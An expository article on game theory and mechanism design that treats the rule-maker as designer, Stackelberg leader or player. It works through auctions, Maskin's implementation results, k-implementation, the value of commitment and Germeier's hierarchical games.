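# The rule-maker as a player: leader-follower and mechanism-design models of an authority that sets the game and takes part in it

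## Games, rules and the place of the rule-maker

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Game theorists usually start with a set of rules and study how people will play under them. In mechanism design, a branch of economics that took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, economists start with a result that somebody wants and look for rules under which people following their own interests would produce it.

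The rule-maker is the person or body that sets the rules or payoffs of a game. Economists also call it the designer, planner, principal or leader, depending on the model. It usually has interests of its own. For example, a seller who announces the terms of an auction wants a high price, and a mayor who sets a tax will spend the revenue. Economists' models differ on whether the rule-maker must follow its own rules and whether it is a player in the game.

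### The parts of a game

A simple auction can illustrate the vocabulary. Each bidder for a single item submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

A *player* is anyone who makes choices in the game and cares how it ends, such as a bidder. A player's *type* is what that player privately knows, for instance that the item is worth 10 to him. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies the player's move in every situation he may face. "Bid exactly what the item is worth to me" is a strategy because it specifies a bid for every type. A *payoff* is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, so a bidder who values the item at 10 and pays 7 gets 3. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the highest rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 is a best response for this bidder, because every such bid wins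 at the same price.

An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Honest bidding by everyone is an equilibrium of this auction. Garrido-Merchán (2026) checks this case by case in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* Against a rival bid of 7, a bidder who values the item at 10 gains nothing by raising his bid to 12 and loses the item by cutting it to 5. Against the same rival bid, a bidder who values the item at 5 but bids 8 wins and ends up 2 worse off.

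*Commitment* is the power to bind oneself to a move or rule, even if one would later prefer to drop it. The seller has this power if she must still sell at 7 after opening an envelope that offers 10.

Players may also choose at random, using a *mixed strategy* that gives each move a probability. A player's payoff is then the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Some games have no equilibrium without mixed strategies. For example, two people each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

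A game can have several equilibria. In a stag hunt, each of two hunters gets 4 if they hunt the stag together, 3 from hunting hares whatever the other does, and less than 3 from hunting the stag alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. A rule-maker may therefore be able to write the rules but not to choose among the equilibria they allow.

### Game form and game

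Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for his work on mechanism design, built his theory on the difference between a game and its rules. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, trace this to the distinction he drew in 1962 between the environment, meaning what people own, want and can produce, and the mechanism by which a society trades and decides what to make. In the 1970s he and others replaced this rather abstract idea of a mechanism with the game form, which is game theory's term for the rules of a game without the players' preferences.

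In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) defines a game form as a set of strategies for each player and an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies. A game has the same strategy sets but has payoff functions instead of the outcome function. In his example of an election, the outcome is George W. Bush's win in 2000, and each participant's payoff is a number representing how they felt about it.

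Let s be a combination of strategies, one for each player, and let h be the outcome function, which gives the physical outcome h(s). If player i attaches the value uᵢ(a) to an outcome a, then player i's payoff in the game is uᵢ(h(s)). Legislation can change the game form by changing the available strategies or h, but it can't change uᵢ directly, so it affects payoffs only through the game form. Payoffs can also change while the game form stays the same, if what people want changes.

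Strictly speaking, a rule-maker sets the outcome of each combination of moves, including any fines and subsidies, and the players' preferences over those outcomes determine the payoffs. Economists often ignore the distinction between outcomes and payoffs when the outcomes are sums of money, and this causes few problems.

For other purposes the distinction is essential. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, describes a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes", and he needs the concept because his theorem covers all possible preferences. A dominant strategy is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. A game form that leaves nothing to chance can guarantee every player such a strategy, whatever the players want, only if it has fewer than three possible outcomes or one player decides alone. The sealed-bid auction avoids this restriction because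 the model limits what bidders can want, with each caring only about his own value minus his own price.

All this assumes that someone can write down the game form. Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that real rule-makers often cannot, citing the drafting of the United States constitution. The delegates wanted different things, but much of their argument was about which outcomes a given set of rules would lead to. They could not list every action open to the future players or say what would result from each. Academic papers avoid the problem because convention requires them to specify the game form exactly.

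### A game with two moves each

A small game shows why the rule-maker's position matters. She picks Up or Down, and the other player picks Left or Right. In each cell, the first number is her payoff and the second is his.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

She could be a mayor who sets a high tax (Up) or a low one (Down), and he could be a factory owner who keeps his present plant (Left) or builds a larger one (Right). The mayor likes revenue and likes the larger plant even more. The owner wants to build if the tax is low and to keep his present plant if it is high. The story fits his payoffs only loosely, since a real owner with a small plant would also welcome a low tax, but the table gives him 0 in that case. This does not affect his decision, because he cannot set the tax and so only needs to compare his payoffs within each row.

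Suppose first that both choose at the same time. If the owner picks Left, Up gives her 2 and Down gives her 1. If he picks Right, Up gives her 4 and Down gives her 3. Up is better by 1 in either case, so it is her dominant strategy. Playing Down with probability q would lower her expected payoff by q, whatever he does. If he thinks she will play Up with probability p, Left is worth p to him and Right is worth 1 − p. He can work out that she will play Up for certain, so he picks Left. The only equilibrium is (Up, Left), and she gets 2.

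Down-Right would give her 3 and leave him no worse off. It is not an equilibrium because, as they both know, once he has settled on Right she does better to switch to Up and take 4.

The payoffs are Garrido-Merchán's. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) presents the same game as a common textbook illustration, but with each of the row player's payoffs lower by 1. Subtracting 1 from all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which strategies that player prefers, so the two versions have the same equilibrium.

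The example also illustrates Hurwicz's distinction. Its game form consists of each player's two moves and the four physical situations they can produce: a high tax and a small plant, a high tax and a large plant, and so on. Suppose a national law forbids the high tax, which removes the top row. The owner compares 0 with 1 and builds, and the mayor gets 3. The players' preferences are the same as before, and the law has changed what both can expect only by changing the game form.

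### Fixed and revisable rules

In the simultaneous game, neither player knows the other's choice, but people usually learn a rule before they act on it. The outcome then depends on what the rule-maker can do after people have acted.

A *fixed rule* stays as announced whatever the players do or reveal. The mayor announces the tax, the owner hears it and decides whether to build, and the tax then falls due at the announced rate. Economists call this a Stackelberg or leader-follower model, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* states its central condition, which is that the commitment is absolute and the leader cannot backtrack. A mayor bound in this way can announce Down and get 3.

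A *revisable rule* is one that the rule-maker may change after seeing some of the play. Suppose the mayor again announces a tax and the owner decides whether to build, but she can now change the rate after seeing his choice and before the tax falls due. The high tax gives her 4 rather than 3 if he has built, and 2 rather than 1 if he has not, so she sets it high either way. The owner foresees this and does not build, so play ends at Up-Left whatever she announced at the start.

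A fixed rule can be conditional. An income tax schedule takes more from people who earn more, and a sealed-bid auction sets a price that depends on the bids, but both are fixed rules as long as the formula does not change. A rule is revisable when the rule-maker is free to replace the formula.

Many situations lie in between. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) deals with a designer who can commit to short-term contracts but not to long-term ones. Her rule holds for the present round, but she can use what she learns to write a new one for the next. For example, a seller who meets the same buyer every week may honour this week's terms and still use his answers to set next week's price. A buyer who expects this has a reason to misreport this week. The standard assumption in the theory of repeated dealings is that the designer can bind herself at the outset for the whole relationship.

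*Discretion* is at the far end, where no rule binds the rule-maker at any stage. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, define a discretionary policy as choosing, at each point, the best decision given the current situation and a correct evaluation of the situation at the end of the period. Their policymaker has an agreed social objective and knows what her actions will do and when, and nothing in the definition implies carelessness or bad faith.

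### Three questions and four views

Models of a rule-maker differ in whether her rule binds her, whether she has a payoff of her own, and whether she also makes moves in the game.

Nearly every rule-maker in the literature has preferences over outcomes, but models differ in whether those preferences still affect the result once play has begun. Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997) remark in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player* that in the standard theory a machine or a "mindless servant" could run the mechanism once the planner has designed it. Her preferences guide her choice of rule, and she has nothing to decide afterwards. In their own model she cannot commit to a rule. She hears the players' messages and then picks the outcome she likes best given what she now believes, so her preferences affect the result a second time. Even a planner who cares only about the public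 good has a payoff in this sense, and it may tempt her to depart from what she announced, as a selfish planner's would.

A rule-maker can be completely bound by her own rule and still take part in the game. In *Interactive Implementation*, Baliga and Sjöström (1999) describe a principal who commits irrevocably to an outcome function that depends partly on a message from her. She sends this message at the same time as the other players send theirs.

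Researchers have taken four views of the rule-maker. In the first, she stands outside the game. She chooses the rule in advance, is bound by it, and makes no move while the others play. In the second, found in leader-follower models, she is a player with her own payoff who moves first and cannot take the move back. In the third, she cannot commit to a move in advance, so she waits to see what the others do or say and then responds in whatever way suits her best at the time. In the fourth, a rule consists of the conduct of the people who follow and enforce it, and the rule-maker is one player among many. Hurwicz came close to this last view when he counted illegal moves among those that players can actually make.

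## The rule-maker outside the game, bound by the rule

*The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 2011) treats the economic system as the unknown in a problem. *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) calls mechanism design the "engineering" side of economic theory.

The approach grew out of a dispute in the 1930s over whether a planned economy could do as well as a market. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that it could, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. According to Maskin, Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because nobody had defined terms such as "decentralization". To compare the two systems, he needed terms that applied to both and a point of view outside them.

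The designer can be a government that decides how to pay for public goods, a seller who picks an auction format, or the framers of a constitution. A home buyer and a builder who write their own contract are designers too. The problem is hard because the designer lacks information. A government could order the best public goods by law if it knew which ones they were. But it doesn't know what its citizens want, and they may gain by misstating their preferences, so the rules have to draw the information out during play.

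The designer's part ends when she publishes the rules. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) defines a mechanism as a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an outcome to the players' messages, whether true or false. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences issued the paper as background for the prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

### The revelation principle

A designer could try an unlimited number of game forms, including auctions in several rounds, votes, haggling and lotteries. The revelation principle lets her limit her search to incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. A *direct mechanism* is a game form in which each player's only move is to report his type. It is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. According to the principle, any equilibrium outcome of any game form is also the outcome of honest reporting in some incentive-compatible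 direct mechanism.

The proof starts with any game form and any equilibrium of it, in which a player of type t sends the message m(t). The designer instead asks each player for his type, converts each reported type t into the message m(t), and applies the old outcome function to those messages. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. A player of type t who reports t′ gets what the message m(t′) would have got him in the old game. He could have sent m(t′) then, and it was no better for him than m(t), because m(t) was part of an equilibrium. So he has no reason to lie about his type. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, remarks that a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller could already have gained by "lying to himself".

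For example, two bidders compete in a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays his own bid. Their values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each bids half his value. (Against a rival who does this, a bid of b, up to 1/2, wins with probability 2b, and a bidder with value v maximises 2b(v − b) at b = v/2.) In the direct version, a bidder with value 0.8 reports 0.8 and the seller enters a bid of 0.4 for him. If he reports 0.6, she enters 0.3, which he could have bid in the original auction but did not want to. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* describes the new mechanism as the old one wrapped in an interface layer that plays on each person's behalf, much as eBay's proxy agents bid for their users.

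One step of the proof requires the designer, who now knows every player's type, to use that information only to compute m(t). For example, a seller who puts a price tag of 1/2 on an object learns only whether her single buyer's value reaches 1/2. In the direct version, she learns that his value is 0.8 and must still charge him 1/2. If she were free to act on the report, she would ask for nearly 0.8, and a buyer who foresaw this would not report 0.8. Without the designer's commitment, the principle does not hold in this form. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, builds this condition into the set-up by having the players report separately and confidentially to a "trustworthy" mediator.

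### A seller who keeps the unsold good

The principle makes it possible to work out the best way to sell something. Suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller, and there is one buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. At a price of p, he buys with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Myerson gives the same case on a scale of 0 to 100, with a price of 50 and an expected revenue of 25, and his theorem implies that no other selling procedure earns more. A seller who always sold the object, whatever value the buyer reported, would earn nothing, because the buyer would never report more than a tiny value.

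Now suppose two bidders compete in a second-price auction, where each does best by bidding their true value. Without a reserve price, the seller receives the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. With a reserve price of 1/2, she refuses any bid below 1/2, and if only one bidder bids above it, that bidder pays 1/2.

| Bidders' values | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve of 1/2 |
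|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All cases | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

Both values are low a quarter of the time, and the reserve then loses her 1/6 on average. Exactly one is high half the time, in which case the reserve gains her an average of 1/4. Her expected revenue therefore rises by 1/8 − 1/24 = 1/12.

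It is no accident that 1/2 is the best price in both cases. For a bidder with value t, let F(t) be the probability that his value is t or less, and let f(t) be the density at t. Myerson defines

c(t) = t − (1 − F(t)) / f(t).

He proves that the seller's expected revenue is the average of c(t) for whoever gets the object, counting zero when nobody does, as long as a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. The term subtracted from t is the revenue the seller gives up to keep bidders with higher values honest. They could pretend to be of type t, so selling to type t forces her to leave them more money. With uniform values, c(t) = 2t − 1, which is negative below 1/2, so selling to a bidder with value 0.4 reduces her expected revenue overall, although the bidder would pay something for the object.

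The number of bidders does not enter c(t), so the best reserve is 1/2 however many there are. The payment rule does not enter it either. Two auctions earn the same on average if they always give the object to the same bidder and give the lowest type an expected payoff of zero. For example, if two bidders each offer half their value and the winner pays his bid, the auction earns 1/3 on average, because the higher of the two values averages 2/3. A second-price auction without a reserve earns the same.

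With two bidders, there is a one in four chance that no bid reaches 1/2. The seller must then keep an object that is worthless to her, even though the bidders would pay something for it, because her expected revenue of 5/12 depends on doing so. Suppose the seller with one buyer instead returns the day after a refusal with a lower price. Believing his value to be below 1/2, she would ask for 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 who expects this gains 0.1 by accepting today and 0.35 by waiting, so he refuses the first price, and the calculation behind it no longer applies. In the auction, the seller must also refrain from inventing a rival bid just below the highest one after she has opened the envelopes.

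### Making every equilibrium a good one

The revelation principle concerns one equilibrium at a time, but a mechanism with a good equilibrium may also have bad ones. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that this game has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from the best attainable to some with no gains from trade.

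Novikov's survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) distinguishes two standards of implementation. Under *partial implementation*, at least one equilibrium gives a result the designer wants. Under *full implementation*, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the ones she wants, whatever the players' preferences are. In the 1970s, Maskin worked out which goals can be fully implemented when the players know one another's preferences but the designer does not.

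His lecture gives the example of an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings of the fuels depend on which of two states of the world holds. They know the state, but the authority doesn't.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
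| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. It could ask them for the state and toss a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would always report state 2, and Bob would always report state 1 for the opposite reason. The authority would get the right fuel half the time. Maskin's solution is to have them play this game form instead:

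| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then picks Top, because she prefers oil to nuclear. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob then picks Right, because he prefers gas to nuclear. Each state has one equilibrium, which gives the fuel the authority wants, oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

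The authority never has to supply nuclear power, but the scheme depends on the threat of it. Nuclear is always one player's last choice, so the players might expect the authority to back out if they chose Bottom and Left. If they expected it to supply gas instead, Alice would switch to Bottom in state 1 to get her favourite fuel. If they expected oil, Bob would switch to Left in state 2 to get his. The authority therefore has to be ready to impose a fuel it wants in neither state, and the players have to believe it would.

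Maskin's condition for full implementation is *monotonicity*. Suppose the designer wants outcome *a* in one state. Suppose also that, for every alternative *b*, everyone who liked *a* at least as well as *b* in that state still does in a second state. Monotonicity requires that the designer still want *a* in the second state.

No mechanism can implement a goal that lacks this property. If one did, a would be an equilibrium outcome in the old state, so no player could get an outcome he likes better than a by changing only his own move. That would still hold in the new state, because a has not fallen relative to any other outcome in any player's ranking. So a would be an equilibrium outcome there too, even if the designer did not want it. Maskin varies the energy example to show this. Bob's ranking is the same in both states, and in state 2 Alice swaps only her bottom two, coal and nuclear.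 If the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2, no game form can implement that goal, because oil has not fallen in either player's ranking.

Monotonicity is nearly enough for implementation. Maskin proved that a monotonic goal can be implemented if there are at least three players and the goal gives no one a veto, meaning that an outcome all players but one rank first always counts as desirable. The proofs usually construct the mechanism. In the game forms that Postlewaite and Schmeidler describe, each player announces everyone's preferences, including his own, and if all the announcements agree, the designer carries out what the goal prescribes for those preferences. She must be able to punish anyone who deviates, but with only two players she may be unable to tell which of them did. With three or more, she can identify a lone deviator because the other announcements agree.

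Postlewaite and Schmeidler are uneasy about how much these constructions require of people. Each player has to know everyone's preferences exactly, and a tiny mistake can have terrible results. In one such game form for an economy of traders, a person who plays correctly may lose everything he owns because someone else did not. Postlewaite and Schmeidler had proposed a different game in 1978, in which traders state how much they want to sell and how much money they will spend. In that game, small mistakes have small effects. But its good equilibria are only approximately efficient, even with many traders, and in others no one trades at all.

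### An outsider who can only promise money

Maskin's designer writes the whole game form, but the "interested party" in Monderer and Tennenholtz's *K-Implementation* (2011) has much less power. The game already exists, and she can't change its rules, forbid a move or fine anyone. She can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, and the players believe she will pay.

In their example two people each choose between a fast and a slow service provider, and sharing a provider halves its value to both.

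| | Second uses fast | Second uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| First uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants them to use different providers. She promises the first player 10 if both use the fast one, and the second player 10 if both use the slow one. Counting these promises, the first player does better with fast whether the second chooses fast (13 against 4) or slow (6 against 2). The second does better with slow whether the first chooses fast (4 against 3) or slow (12 against 6). They end up on different providers, so she pays nothing.

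The general result covers any finite game in which every player has at least two strategies. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that players avoid *dominated* strategies, those for which some other strategy is never worse and sometimes better. Let z be the combination of strategies that the outsider wants, let zᵢ be player i's part in it, and let z₋ᵢ be everyone else's. The least she must pay to secure z is

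k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

The bracket is what player i would gain by being the only one to depart from z. She has to cover that gain with a payment she will actually make, because z is what will happen. She must also make zᵢ attractive when others depart from z, but she can promise as much as she likes for those cases, since they will not arise. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by departing alone, so every term is zero and so is the price. Conversely, any outcome that costs nothing to secure is a Nash equilibrium.

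The formula also gives the cost of securing outcomes that are not equilibria. In the game where the mayor and the factory owner choose at the same time, the mayor would gain 1 by departing from the low tax with the larger plant, and the owner would gain nothing. A national government could therefore secure that outcome by paying the mayor 1 and promising some larger payments that it would never have to make. Securing the high tax with the small plant would cost it nothing.

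All this assumes that the outsider can observe the players' moves and has no move of her own. Private information weakens the result, because she may be unable to tell whether a player has done what she wanted given what he knows. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example of an outcome that no payment, however large, can secure, though they show that certain equilibria in a family of auctions can still be secured at zero price. They also name collusion and breakdowns as open problems. In the example with the two providers, both players could agree to use the fast one, collect the promised 10 and share a total of 16, compared with 10 if they use different providers. If the slow provider fails, the outsider may have to pay in a case she had ruled out.

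### The case for this view

The best reason to study a rule-maker who is fully bound, even if real ones rarely are, is that the others can do no better than she can. Suppose a rule-maker does whatever suits her after hearing the players' messages, and play settles into an equilibrium. She could instead have published a rule at the start committing her to the same choice after each message. The players would face the same consequences and could behave in the same way, so the published rule would have an equilibrium that is just as good for her.

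Myerson works out such a ceiling for a simple sale. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a possible buyer, each with probability 1/2, and each knows only his own value. Both would gain from trade unless the values are 80 and 20. A mediator could propose trade at the midpoint of the two reported values whenever the buyer's is higher. But an owner with value 0 would then lie, because he expects 45 if he claims 80 (half the time he sells at 90) and only 30 if he is honest (he sells at 10 or 50, equally likely).

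In the best incentive-compatible plan, an owner with value 0 sells to a buyer with value 100 at a price of 50. If the values are 0 and 20, or 80 and 100, the mediator allows the sale with probability only 5/6, at a price of 20 or 80 respectively. An owner with value 0 then expects 33.33 whether he tells the truth or claims 80. The plan misses one good trade in every twelve meetings, and by the revelation principle no form of bargaining between these two people can miss fewer. Before this theory, an economist might have called the missed trades a defect of the institution, but economists can now compare an institution with the best that any rules could achieve. When both sides' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the Academy notes, the double auction has an equilibrium that achieves this best result. In that equilibrium, trade takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the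 seller's by at least 1/4, which captures 27/32 of the possible gains.

The same analysis shows what a legislator can and can't change. No trading procedure will recover the missed trades in Myerson's example, but changing who owns the object at the start will. If the person whose value is 20 or 100 owns it, the mediator can propose a price of 50 and let each side accept or refuse, and the object always ends up with whoever values it more. Similarly, a government whose goal fails the monotonicity test can stop looking for cleverer rules and reconsider the goal.

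A rule can also induce honesty even when its author based it on mistaken beliefs. Myerson points out that a seller may be wrong about how bidders' values are distributed and so set the wrong reserve price. This mistake costs her revenue, but honest bidding remains an equilibrium of her auction.

Some rule-makers are bound by their own rules. As Maskin observes, electoral procedures are usually set long in advance, sometimes in a constitution, and the people who wrote them may be dead by the time anyone votes. A builder who signs a contract can expect a court to hold him to it. Postlewaite and Schmeidler doubt that anyone can write down the full game form of a constitution, but they make an exception for computer protocols, whose designers can specify every move and its result. Monderer and Tennenholtz consider a system administrator who runs programs that users submit. She may not alter the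 programs but can read them, so her promises can depend even on the probabilities with which a program chooses its moves. If a seller's auction runs on code that she cannot change, the object stays unsold when no bid reaches 1/2, and the bidders know this before they bid.

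## The rule-maker as the player who moves first

In a leader-follower model, the rule-maker is the player who moves first, whereas a mechanism designer takes no further part in the game once she has published the rules. The other players see the leader's move before they choose their own, so it affects them much as a rule would, by changing which responses benefit them.

### Stackelberg's duopoly

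The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published the first model of this kind in 1934, for a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Antoine Augustin Cournot had analysed such a market in 1838, with both firms choosing their output at the same time. Suppose the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the price is a − q₁ − q₂ for some constant a, and production costs nothing.

Firm 1 earns q₁(a − q₁ − q₂). For a given q₂, its profit is highest at q₁ = (a − q₂)/2, and firm 2's best response has the same form. If the firms choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for each to produce a/3. The price is then a/3 and each firm earns a²/9.

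If firm 1 instead chooses first and firm 2 observes its choice, firm 2 responds with (a − q₁)/2. The price is then also (a − q₁)/2, so firm 1 earns q₁(a − q₁)/2. Firm 1 maximizes its profit by producing a/2 and earns a²/8. Firm 2 produces a/4 and earns a²/16.

The leader gains because a firm that faces a large rival output cuts its own. The leader's technology and information are no better than before. But once firm 2 has settled on a/4, firm 1 could raise its profit from 8a²/64 to 9a²/64 by producing 3a/8 instead. If it could still switch, firm 2 would expect this and produce more than a/4, and the firms would end up back at a/3 each. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit the economist Thomas Schelling with stating the general conditions in 1960: a commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it.

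Moving first can also be a disadvantage. In matching pennies, whoever shows a coin first loses. The value of leading therefore depends on what the leader can commit to.

### What each kind of commitment is worth

In the game between the mayor and the factory owner, the high tax (Up) gives her 2 if he keeps his present plant (Left) and 4 if he builds a larger one (Right). The low tax (Down) gives her 1 and 3. He gets 1 from Up-Left and from Down-Right, and 0 otherwise. Her payoff depends on how she can bind herself:

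| What the mayor can do | What she does | His choice | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freely after he has moved | Up, whatever he did | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Commit to one move | Down | Right | 3 | 1 |
| Commit to a mixed strategy | Up or Down, with probability 1/2 each | Right | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Commit to a response rule | Down after Left; after Right, Up with probability 1 − ε | Right | 4 − ε | ε |

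The even mix makes Left and Right equally good for the owner, and the table assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour. If he might not, she can choose Up slightly less than half the time and get almost 3.5 for certain.

A *response rule* is a function that the leader announces in advance, specifying what she will do after each possible move by the follower. Under the rule in the table, if the owner keeps his plant, the leader sets the low tax and he gets nothing. If he builds, she nearly always sets the high tax, but with a small probability ε she sets the low one. His expected payoff from building is therefore ε, which is more than zero, so he builds.

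The mayor acts after the owner in both the first row, her worst result, and the last, her best. Seeing his choice first doesn't help her if she is free to respond as she likes, because he knows she will then set the high tax. She does better in the last row because she has committed to a response she would not want to carry out. If he kept his plant, the promised low tax would leave her 1 worse off, but he doesn't keep it, so she never takes that loss.

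The owner gets less as the rule-maker's power to commit grows. He does as well when she commits to a low tax as when she responds freely, but he loses half his payoff under the mixed strategy and nearly all of it under the response rule.

### Committing to a mixed strategy

When a leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower knows the probability of each move but not which move will be drawn. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* treats this as a stronger advantage than commitment to a single move. If the mayor sets the high tax with probability p, keeping the old plant is worth p to the owner and building is worth 1 − p. He builds as long as p is below 1/2. Her expected payoff is then 3 + p, so she gains from raising p until he would no longer build.

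In security patrols, a follower can know the leader's probabilities without knowing what the leader will do on a given day. Someone who watches an airport for weeks may learn how often guards check each entrance and still not know where they will be tomorrow. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists leader-follower systems that security services have used to plan patrols at Los Angeles airport, air marshal schedules, United States Coast Guard work and ticket inspections on public transport.

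Mixed commitment also removes the disadvantage of going first in the coin game, because a player who commits to showing each side half the time does as well as in simultaneous play. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as those she could get in the simultaneous game.

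The main idea of the proof is to take any equilibrium of the simultaneous game and have the leader commit to her part of it. The follower's part is still a best response. If he was mixing, he is indifferent among the moves he mixed, and at least one of them gives her no less than her equilibrium payoff. So she does at least as well as before if he breaks ties in her favour. In most games she doesn't need him to, because a tiny change in her probabilities makes the move she wants his only best response. Von Stengel and Zamir call such a move *inducible*.

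The exceptions are games whose payoffs contain exact ties. For example, if the follower gets the same payoff from every outcome, no commitment can influence him. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) restates von Stengel and Zamir's result that the leader's possible payoffs in such games form an interval. The lower end is at least her worst Nash equilibrium payoff, and the upper end is at least her best one.

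Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best mixed commitment. The method takes each of the follower's moves in turn and finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which that move is a best response. Suppose she plays move i with probability pᵢ, and the moves i and j together give her u(i, j) and him v(i, j). For his move j, she maximises

Σᵢ pᵢ u(i, j), subject to Σᵢ pᵢ v(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ v(i, k) for each of his other moves k.

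The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The leader solves one for each of the follower's moves and picks the best result. In the mayor's game, the programme for Left maximises 1 + p with p at least 1/2 and gives 2. The programme for Right maximises 3 + p with p at most 1/2 and gives 3.5, so she chooses the even mix.

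In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk merge these programmes into one. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. The merged programme finds the probabilities for this draw that are best for the leader, but it requires only the follower to be willing to obey, because the leader is already committed. It therefore has fewer constraints than the search for the leader's best correlated equilibrium, so its solution can't be worse for her, which helps to explain von Stengel and Zamir's theorem.

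### Germeier's games

Yuri Germeier, a mathematician at the Computing Center of the USSR Academy of Sciences, developed a general theory of the response rule. According to Novikov, Germeier published his main theorem in 1971 and a monograph in 1976, which Anatol Rapoport translated into English ten years later. In the same years, economists were independently studying announced schedules, such as an income tax that depends on earnings. They mostly maximised expected payoffs, whereas Germeier asked what the leader could guarantee even if the follower broke every tie against her.

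The entry *Game with a hierarchy structure* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes three of his games. Player I is the leader, with move x₁ and payoff f₁(x₁, x₂). Player II is the follower, with move x₂ and payoff f₂(x₁, x₂).

- In Γ₁, the leader announces a move x₁ and the follower responds. This is Stackelberg's game.
- In Γ₂, the leader will see the follower's move, and she announces a response rule x₁(x₂) in advance.
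- In Γ₃, the follower submits a response rule of his own, x₂(x₁), which says how he will answer each of her moves. She announces in advance which move she will make for each rule he might submit.

Let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the most that the leader can guarantee in each game. They always satisfy G₁ ≤ G₃ ≤ G₂. The sequence can continue indefinitely, starting with a Γ₄ in which she responds to his response to her response rule, but she can guarantee only G₂ in every even-numbered game and G₃ in every odd-numbered game after Γ₁.

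To find G₂, start with the worst that the leader can do to the follower. If she responds to each of his moves in the way that hurts him most, the best he can secure is

L₂ = max over x₂ of min over x₁ of f₂(x₁, x₂).

No threat can push him below this level, but she can steer him to any pair of moves that gives him more than L₂. Let K be the highest payoff she can get, or get arbitrarily close to, from such pairs. She picks one that gives her nearly K and announces that she will play her part if he plays his, and will otherwise respond in the way that is worst for him. He gets more than L₂ if he plays his part and at most L₂ if he doesn't, so he plays it.

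Sometimes she does better without a target. Some of the follower's moves are safe, in the sense that they secure him L₂ whatever she does. She can announce that she will answer any safe move in the way she likes best and punish every other move. He will then make a safe move, and in the worst case it is the one she likes least. Let M be her payoff from her best response in that case. Germeier's theorem is that

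G₂ = max(K, M).

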